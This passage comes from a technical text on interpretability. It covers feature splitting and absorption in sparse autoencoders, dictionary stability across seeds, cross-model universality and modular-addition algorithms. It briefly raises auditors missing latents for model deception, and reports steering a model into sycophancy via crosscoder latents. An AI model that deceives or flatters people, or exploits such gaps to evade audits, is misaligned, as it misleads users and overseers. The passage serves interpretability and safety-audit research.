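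Suppose that the directions for blue, $\mathbf{b}$, and square, $\mathbf{s}$, are perpendicular and have length one, and that a blue square produces the activation vector $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}$. The two dictionaries reconstruct it as

$$\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s} = 1\cdot\mathbf{b} + 1\cdot\mathbf{s} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the L1 penalty is 2 with six latents and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with nine, so the less basic list has the lower loss. If all nine combinations are equally common, adding just one latent, for blue squares, to the original six lowers the average penalty from 2 to about 1.93.

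A TopK autoencoder has a similar incentive, since using one latent in place of two frees a slot that can reduce the error elsewhere. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a pair of latents that both the L1 penalty and TopK favour such mixtures when the reconstruction is equally good. A longer list therefore may not lead to the true features, and in the example it leads away from them. No latent on the longer list stands for blue, although some trace of the colours remains because the directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" overlap, with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.5.

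### Latents with holes in them

The same saving in active latents causes a worse problem when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a basic dictionary would have a latent for each feature and activate both. The dictionary can activate one fewer latent by adding some of the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*", but its label will probably not mention the exception. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

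They chose first letters because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts with a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They compared two ways of reading the first letter from the model's activations. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. The other was the best-matching latent in each autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. None of these latents did as well as the probe.

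One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S. But it stayed off for "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent for the word "short" was active. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching this latent off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that seemed to be about a particular word.

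Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in artificial data where they knew the true features. The data had four features with mutually perpendicular directions, and the autoencoder had four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features' directions.

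Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably understates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly takes over. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the information to another token.

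Suppose an auditor finds a latent that is active on a hundred examples of deception and on nothing else. The usual way to check a label is to read the texts on which the latent is most active. This would confirm that the latent detects deception, but it wouldn't reveal a type of deception on which the latent is always off, because the auditor would never read examples of that type.

### Is there a right dictionary size?

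Leask and colleagues call a list canonical if it is unique (no other list is equally good), complete (it includes every feature) and atomic (none of its features break down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with a new method for each, mostly on dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019.

SAE stitching tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by inserting latents from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary. It is then called a reconstruction latent, and it replaces the similar latents in the smaller dictionary instead of being added to them. Testing every combination would take too long, so latents are sorted by how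 closely their directions match. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

By this standard, 657 latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary were novel compared with the 768-latent one. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. That gap was about twice the larger dictionary's, whose errors were 2.52 and 2.23. Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. By alternately adding novel latents and swapping the others, the researchers could move from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step.

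This shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. It doesn't show that every dictionary must be, but the error was still falling at 98,304 latents. A common measure of quality can hide how much is missing. Setting the activations to zero lowers the model's performance, and the measure is the share of that drop recovered by running the model on the reconstructed activations instead. Even the dictionary of 768 latents recovers 91.5%.

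Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". To find out whether the larger dictionary's latents were mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first autoencoder's latents. The meta-SAE described 49,152 latents using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four for each latent. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke down a latent for rugby into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The breakdown of a latent for the Android operating system was less tidy and included Californian cities as well as mobile phones and operating systems.

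As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also had similar directions to the latents in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, which supports the idea that latents in large dictionaries are combinations of those in small ones.

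The evidence that latents aren't atomic has two weaknesses. First, the meta-SAE explains only about 55% of the variance in their directions, so its breakdown of a typical latent leaves much out. Second, even if the Einstein direction is a sum of simpler directions, the model might use it as a unit, for example to recall when Einstein was born. Testing this would require studying the model's circuits, because the meta-SAE analyzes only the directions.

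Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to find canonical units, though they don't claim that no such units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. When they tested how well single latents could classify texts, for example by language or by the sentiment of a review, the best autoencoder size varied with the dataset. Their advice is harder to follow for someone who wants to list everything in the model, because the length of that list shouldn't depend on the task.

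### When a feature is a curve

Some features may also split because they are continuous, like the circle on which some language models store the days of the week. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. With more latents, the autoencoders covered the circle with shorter arcs, one per latent, and the loss kept falling slightly for dozens of latents. The list would then have dozens of entries for one feature. Splitting of this kind would affect how many rare features a long list finds.

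If the manifold is common enough, covering it more finely can reduce the loss more than learning a rare feature would. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the autoencoder minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature. For a simple on-off feature, the first latent removes most of the loss and further ones are useless, so a longer dictionary just goes on to the next most common feature. For a manifold, the loss may fall gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$. Suppose that all features behave this way and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If it is smaller, that number grows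 only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as long finds only about five times as many features. A single very common feature can be enough to cause this shortfall if it is a manifold. In one simulation with such a feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features because most of the latents went to that manifold.

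Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, since nobody knows the real frequencies or shapes. The best evidence against it comes from their experiments. A real feature probably varies in strength as well as position, so its points would form a thick ring rather than a thin circle. On rings and their higher-dimensional equivalents, the autoencoders stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. Dense tiling should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but the researchers found few of these in Gemma Scope. Each one they examined closely had a near-duplicate that was never active, and many responded to single digits or letters, which might be left over from an earlier attempt to cover a manifold.

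### What no latent accounts for

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and whatever it misses isn't on the list. Some researchers call this remainder dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied it in two Gemma models and one Llama model in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They were following up on a finding by Gao and other OpenAI researchers that the error falls predictably as the dictionary grows but seems to level off above zero.

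They split each activation vector into three parts:

$$\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\hat{\mathbf{x}}}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Here $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the autoencoder's error from the original vector. This prediction captured about half of the error, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. It would have failed if the errors were random noise. So the autoencoder largely misses whole groups of directions, and some of these could hold features that a longer dictionary would find.

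The nonlinear part seems harder to get rid of. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant when the dictionary grew but the number of active latents didn't, so all the improvement came from the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that these autoencoders can learn. It still affects the models' predictions, though. When the researchers ran the models on incomplete activations, each missing part made the predictions worse roughly in proportion to its size.

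The claim that the nonlinear error would persist in much larger dictionaries is an extrapolation. Part of the error also comes from the tool. A more careful search for the active latents reduced it very slightly, and using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier parts of the model reduced it more. Still, this error threatens a complete list more directly than splitting does, because a feature hidden in the error is missing from the list rather than listed too many times.

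### Changing the training objective

If the loss rewards combinations, one remedy is to change it. Matryoshka SAEs nest several dictionaries inside one another and train each to reconstruct the activations by itself. In the coloured-shapes example, an innermost dictionary with six latents does best by representing the three colours and three shapes. A latent for blue squares in an outer dictionary then adds nothing to the reconstruction. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs split and absorbed features the least but reconstructed the activations less accurately than the other designs.

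Jin and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call cross-sample consistency regularization. Ordinary penalties look at one input at a time, so they can't tell whether the autoencoder uses the same latent for the same feature on different inputs. The new penalty looks at a whole batch. For each latent $i$ and the latent $j$ with the most similar direction, it adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

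where $Z_i$ lists the strengths of latent $i$ across the batch and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative.

For example, suppose a general feature is active at strength 1 on 100 inputs, and a more specific feature is active at strength 1 on four of them. If each has its own latent (the basic pair), the L1 penalties add up to 104. If the specific latent absorbs the general feature on those four inputs, the total is $96 + 4\sqrt{2} \approx 101.7$, so absorption lowers the ordinary penalty. But the sum of the batch norms is lower for the basic pair, at $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{4} = 12$ against $\sqrt{96} + \sqrt{8} \approx 12.6$. The factor $\rho^2$ widens this gap because it is zero for the basic pair, whose directions are perpendicular, and one half for the absorbed pair.

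The penalty reduced both splitting and absorption in dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B without harming reconstruction, and it also reduced absorption in two models with 8 billion parameters. The guarantee behind it depends on the general feature being much more prominent than whatever else the second latent represents, which was true for 88% of the absorbed pairs the researchers checked. They also warn that the penalty may suppress differences between distinct features that happen to have similar directions.

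Both remedies assume that general features are the right ones. That's reasonable for first letters, where the model has been shown to use the general feature. But in the base64 case, researchers learned something about the model from the narrower latents, and a penalty that merged them could have hidden it.

### Do the original features come back?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the dictionaries are often still too short, or allow too few latents to be active at once. They assume that a model's representation of an input is a sum of directions from a fixed list of $M$ atomic features, with at most $K$ active. They prove two results from this assumption and check the proofs by computer. If the inputs are varied enough, no other suitable dictionary can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer active entries per input. A dictionary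 with fewer entries in total must activate at least twice as many at once on some inputs.

The theorem does not cover the coloured-shapes example, where nine combination latents reproduced the inputs with one active latent instead of two. It requires every set of $K$ features to occur together, and their strengths to vary freely. In the example, blue never occurs with red, and every strength is exactly 1. If a faintly blue, very clear square produced $0.3\,\mathbf{b} + 0.9\,\mathbf{s}$, a single "blue square" latent would miss at least a fifth of the vector's squared length, while the two basic latents would still reproduce it exactly. Whether an autoencoder should use combinations therefore depends partly on how much the strengths of real features vary, which neither the example nor the theorem shows.

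A second result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with too few latents to represent every atomic feature. If the number of active latents is right, larger dictionaries should recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. For instance, if the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, a dictionary of $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover only about $\sqrt{m}$ features, up to a constant factor. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

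The theory also explains splitting as a temporary stage. Suppose that a model has atomic features for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent available for these features, the autoencoder learns a general pet latent. With two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn all the atomic features, and the general pet latent returns.

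Peng and colleagues observed this pattern for words starting with A. In a 512-latent dictionary, one latent activated on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups (*ab*, *ah*, *ap* and *as*). In a 2,048-latent dictionary, the best latent for A activated on all the *ah* words but only 24% of the *ab* words and 34% of the *ap* words. With 131,072 latents, a single latent again activated on at least 93% of every group. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents was the main cause. They think the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had the same problem. It contained a cluster of similar latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco, perhaps because each included a shared San Francisco feature.

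Peng and colleagues mainly tested whether latents in a small dictionary have counterparts in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For one of these, the Gemini model, they also retrained three dictionaries with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights, and counted the matching latents between the two runs.

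| Dictionary size | Gemini latents found in every larger dictionary | Nemotron latents found in every larger dictionary | Gemini latents found in a second run of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the 4,096 latents survived five successive doublings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a longer list replaces everything in a shorter one. The test for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, may be too loose. In the coloured-shapes example, "blue" and "blue square" have a similarity of 0.707, so the test would count a combination as the survival of the basic feature. But Peng and colleagues also compared when latents were active, and the strengths of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7 for that correlation, 60% of the Gemini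 latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted.

The largest dictionary in the table gives less support to the idea of a stable list, since fewer than half of its latents persisted through just two doublings. Barely more than half had a match even in a second run of the same size, so much of this instability may come from chance in training rather than from splitting. Other studies of random seeds have also found large differences between runs. At larger sizes, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. This is a problem for safety, because the features an auditor most needs to find may be rare.

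It is also unclear whether the results hold for the models that auditors care about. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased with dictionary size in the residual stream of a language model, where Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their theory. Both findings could be right if language model dictionaries are still at the stage where the general latent has disappeared. In that case, the general latent should reappear in larger dictionaries with more active latents.

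### Does splitting refute the enumeration view?

Splitting doesn't show that a model has no fixed set of features. In the artificial data, the true list had exactly four features, and an autoencoder with four latents still got it wrong. Mixed latents lower the loss whether or not there is a true list, so we learn little from them about whether one exists. By the same reasoning, a dictionary full of sensible labels is weak evidence that its entries are the model's own units.

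The enumeration view is also compatible with some splitting. If an auditor wants to show that "blue" takes no part in a circuit, and "blue" has split cleanly into blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, the auditor has to check three entries instead of one, but the list still covers "blue". Absorption is more dangerous because it makes labels misleading. An auditor checking whether a circuit uses first letters would have no reason to look at a latent labelled "short". And an auditor can't check a feature in the reconstruction error at all. A better training objective may fix splitting and absorption, but nobody has yet shown that one can keep all features out of the reconstruction error.

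Evidence against enumeration itself is therefore more likely to be found in the nonlinear error. Even there, a failure of sparse autoencoders might only mean that the entries should be something other than single directions. A catalogue could include whole manifolds or list parts of the weights, as parameter decomposition tries to do. But the evidence does rule out treating any existing dictionary as the complete list that the safety argument requires.

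## Do separate runs and separate models yield the same features?

If the latents in a sparse autoencoder are a model's real features, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. If features are universal, as Olah and colleagues suspected in 2020, they should also appear in other models. Researchers have tested both predictions, at first by changing only the random initialization and later by comparing models from different companies.

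### Matching two dictionaries

Two dictionaries can hold the same latents in a different order, so researchers have to pair the latents before comparing them. They usually measure the cosine similarity between the latents' directions and count 0.7 or more, an angle of about 45 degrees or less, as a match. Random directions almost never match this closely. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) point out in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.035.

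Pairing every latent with its nearest neighbour can give two latents the same partner. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has similarities of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. If each latent must have its own partner, pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a total similarity of 1.6, while the other pairing gives 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying every possibility.

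In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this algorithm twice, once to compare the decoder directions and once to compare the encoder weights, which determine what activates each latent. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M (a small language model from EleutherAI) using the same data in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two autoencoders with 131,072 latents each shared 30%.

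Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the latent it was paired with in another autoencoder was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some features that people can understand.

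Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, whereas we would expect a larger proportion if they were converging on a true list. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found agreement above 90%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses. They also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, and an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma probably depended on this.

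### Which latents come back?

A latent might fail to reappear because it was noise, or because the second autoencoder described the same part of the activations differently. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. Agreement was higher than Paulo and Belrose found, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

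Stable latents contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable ones barely affected either, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated explanations of unstable latents but in only 11% of those of stable ones. Explanations of stable latents more often described phrases and grammatical constructions.

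Even the unstable latents were partly consistent across runs. Their directions lay in largely the same part of the activation space each time, and that part was smaller than the one occupied by the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. They also recovered the plane, but their latents pointed in different directions within it from run to run, so each latent there reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

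This helps explain the instability, but it may not make the list more useful. In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied a region with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, or more than 450 of 768. We can't infer much about what a latent represents from knowing that it lies somewhere in such a large region. Unstable latents were also found to have little effect on average over ordinary text, but the same would be true of a latent that matters only when a model is deceiving someone.

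Checking whether latents reappear across runs can reveal problems that labels miss. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic methods could still give many latents convincing labels, but few latents were stable. They also pooled latents from several runs and built new dictionaries from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. Training several autoencoders and keeping the latents that recur can therefore produce a more repeatable list.

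### Do more data or a simpler dictionary help?

Training longer reduced the unstable share in GPT-2 at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how much fresh data an autoencoder saw while keeping the number of training steps the same. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent:

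| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, TopK-type design | Shared with the reference, L1 design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality came close to the reference run's with far less data than this kind of matching needed. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the usual quality measures before most of its individual latents have settled. The experiment compares small runs with a large one, so it doesn't show how well two large runs would agree. It may also overstate the agreement between independent runs, because the dictionaries seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints as examples, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be very unlikely.

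Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, dictionaries trained on different amounts of it converge on the same latents. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same latents. The second assumption is much of what supporters of the enumeration view need to show. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different datasets, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched.

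Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the autoencoder's weights. In a small Pythia model, the share of latents that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, counting only latents still in use. But about 90% of the latents had dropped out of use, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement came from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't test whether an ordinary dictionary of 1,700 latents would do as well. Shortening a list of features can make it more repeatable, but this doesn't help much if the goal is a complete list.

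Even matching latents may not play the same role. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares latents that respond to a single word and its variants, which should be among the easiest to match. Removing such a latent from one kind of autoencoder could stop the model from producing the word. In another kind trained on the same model, something else compensated for the loss almost immediately.

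### Models that differ only in their seed

Before sparse autoencoders became the standard tool, researchers looked for universality in single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They chose conditions that should favour universality as much as possible.

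For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will appear by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of that copy. A neuron counted as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed in the medium-sized GPT-2, and about 4% passed in the small version.

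The few universal neurons were unusually easy to understand. Some responded to a particular letter of the alphabet, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one such neuron. Others responded to the position of a token in the text or to the previous token. One neuron in the last layer raised or lowered the model's confidence in its predictions but hardly changed which next token it favored. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend using universality to search for interpretable parts. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal later in training and that disabling them made the model's predictions significantly worse.

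The copies may share more than 1% to 5% of their features. Under superposition, two models can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss. The result is mainly evidence against using neurons as the entries in a catalogue of a network's parts.

### Models of different sizes and families

Larger differences between models make matching harder. An activation vector has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so the cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired latents that were active on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired latents had a similar arrangement in both models.

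They used two measures. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) finds linear transformations that align the two sets of directions. RSA (representational similarity analysis) measures whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Between middle layers of the two Gemma models, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, but still far above chance. Groups of latents for related concepts, such as emotions or dates, were often arranged similarly in both models.

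The main comparisons were between closely related models, such as two sizes of Gemma or two sizes of Pythia, because pairing latents by token requires the models to split text in the same way. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mostly to punctuation, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. The high scores therefore apply to latents already known to respond to some of the same tokens.

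### Why similar geometry isn't enough

Suppose one dictionary has four perpendicular directions, which we can write as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. A second dictionary has the directions

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

The directions in the second dictionary are also perpendicular, cover the same four dimensions, and are the same distance apart as those in the first. A measure of only the overall arrangement would therefore score the two dictionaries as identical. But each direction in the second mixes all four directions in the first, so no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. Lan and colleagues allow for this by proposing that the spaces are similar even if the individual features differ. That would help people transfer techniques between models, but it wouldn't let them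 reuse a list of features entry by entry.

The same problem affects a broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. The evidence comes from comparing how models relate inputs to each other, for example by checking whether two models place the same pictures close together. Two models could both place a wolf near a husky, one because it represents fur and the other because it represents head shape.

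The hypothesis now looks too strong. Similarity scores can rise by chance because of the models' width and depth. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this and finds that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappears, though models still agree on which inputs are close neighbours. They don't agree on how close those neighbours are, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes in summarising this work.

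### One dictionary for several models

A more direct approach is to train one dictionary on several models and see how much of it they share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with three vision models and found shared concepts ranging from simple to abstract. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, gave three vision models a common dictionary plus a private one each. The common dictionary alone explained about 54% of the variation in the activations, and adding the private ones raised this to only 60%, leaving 40% unexplained. The private dictionaries added so little partly because the training objective rewards the common dictionary for reconstructing as much as it can by itself.

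Language models show a similar result. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four models into a common format and trains a single dictionary of 32,768 latents on them, with 32 active at a time. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model that wasn't used to train the dictionary. But the translation step is designed to make the models comparable, so the overlap doesn't show that dictionaries trained separately on each model would match.

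Objectives like these can also hide differences. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that learns one set of latents for two models, with a separate direction in each model for every latent. Because a shared latent reduces the error in both models, training favours shared latents over ones that only one model needs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters this by reserving some latents for each model. It compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

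A steering test showed that the shared latents captured something real. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and used the shared latents to translate it into Qwen's activations. Adding the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The researchers had derived the original direction without the crosscoder, and no single latent closely matched it.

The reserved parts contained differences that matter for safety. A latent found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one found only in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Translating either latent into the other model had almost no effect there. Llama may still have a concept of the party's positions, but it has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's latent. Most of the supposedly exclusive latents didn't correspond to meaningful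 differences in behaviour. The party-alignment latent appeared in every retraining with a new seed, but the American-superiority latent did not.

### Do networks that learn the same task use the same algorithm?

Even two networks with the same features might use them differently. The best-known test of this uses modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 9 = 5. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small transformer does this with 113 numbers instead of 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names this method the Clock and describes a second method, the Pizza, found in similar networks.

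Both methods represent each number as a point on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 9 is at 270. Their coordinates are roughly (−0.5, −0.87) and (0, −1). The Clock adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta_8+\theta_9)=\cos\theta_8\cos\theta_9-\sin\theta_8\sin\theta_9=(-0.5)(0)-(-0.87)(-1)=-0.87$$

$$\sin(\theta_8+\theta_9)=\sin\theta_8\cos\theta_9+\cos\theta_8\sin\theta_9=(-0.87)(0)+(-0.5)(-1)=0.5$$

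The point (−0.87, 0.5) is at 150 degrees, which is the angle for 5. The network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(\theta_8+\theta_9-\theta_c)$. The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for 4 and 6, and lower for everything else.

The Pizza averages the coordinates instead of multiplying them, which gives the midpoint between the two numbers. For 8 and 9, the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.93), at 255 degrees. For 1 and 4, which also add up to 5, it is (0.18, 0.68), at 75 degrees. These midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. Every pair that adds up to 5 has its midpoint on that line, unless the two numbers are directly opposite each other and the midpoint is the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza. The network can identify the line by taking absolute values along several axes, because these are the same for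 a point and its opposite.

The drawback is that midpoints near the centre give a weak signal. The score for answer $c$ is roughly

$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

For 8 and 9, the first factor is 0.97. For 11 and 6, which also add up to 5, it is 0.26, and for 1 and 7 it is zero. The networks compensate by using several circles with different step sizes, so numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

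Researchers can tell the methods apart because a Clock network's scores depend only on the sum, while a Pizza network's also depend on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, while networks whose attention simply averaged the inputs tended towards the Pizza. Some networks combined several methods or used more complicated ones. Both the Clock and the Pizza represent the input numbers as positions on circles, so a catalogue of input features would look much the same for each and wouldn't show which method a network uses.

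Later work disputes whether these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers in a different way, and together they leave only one. *On the Geometry and Topology of Neural Circuits for Modular Addition* (2025), by members of the same team, analysed hundreds of circuits, treating all the neurons that work on one circle as a single unit instead of interpreting them one by one. It concluded that both kinds of attention lead to equivalent representations.

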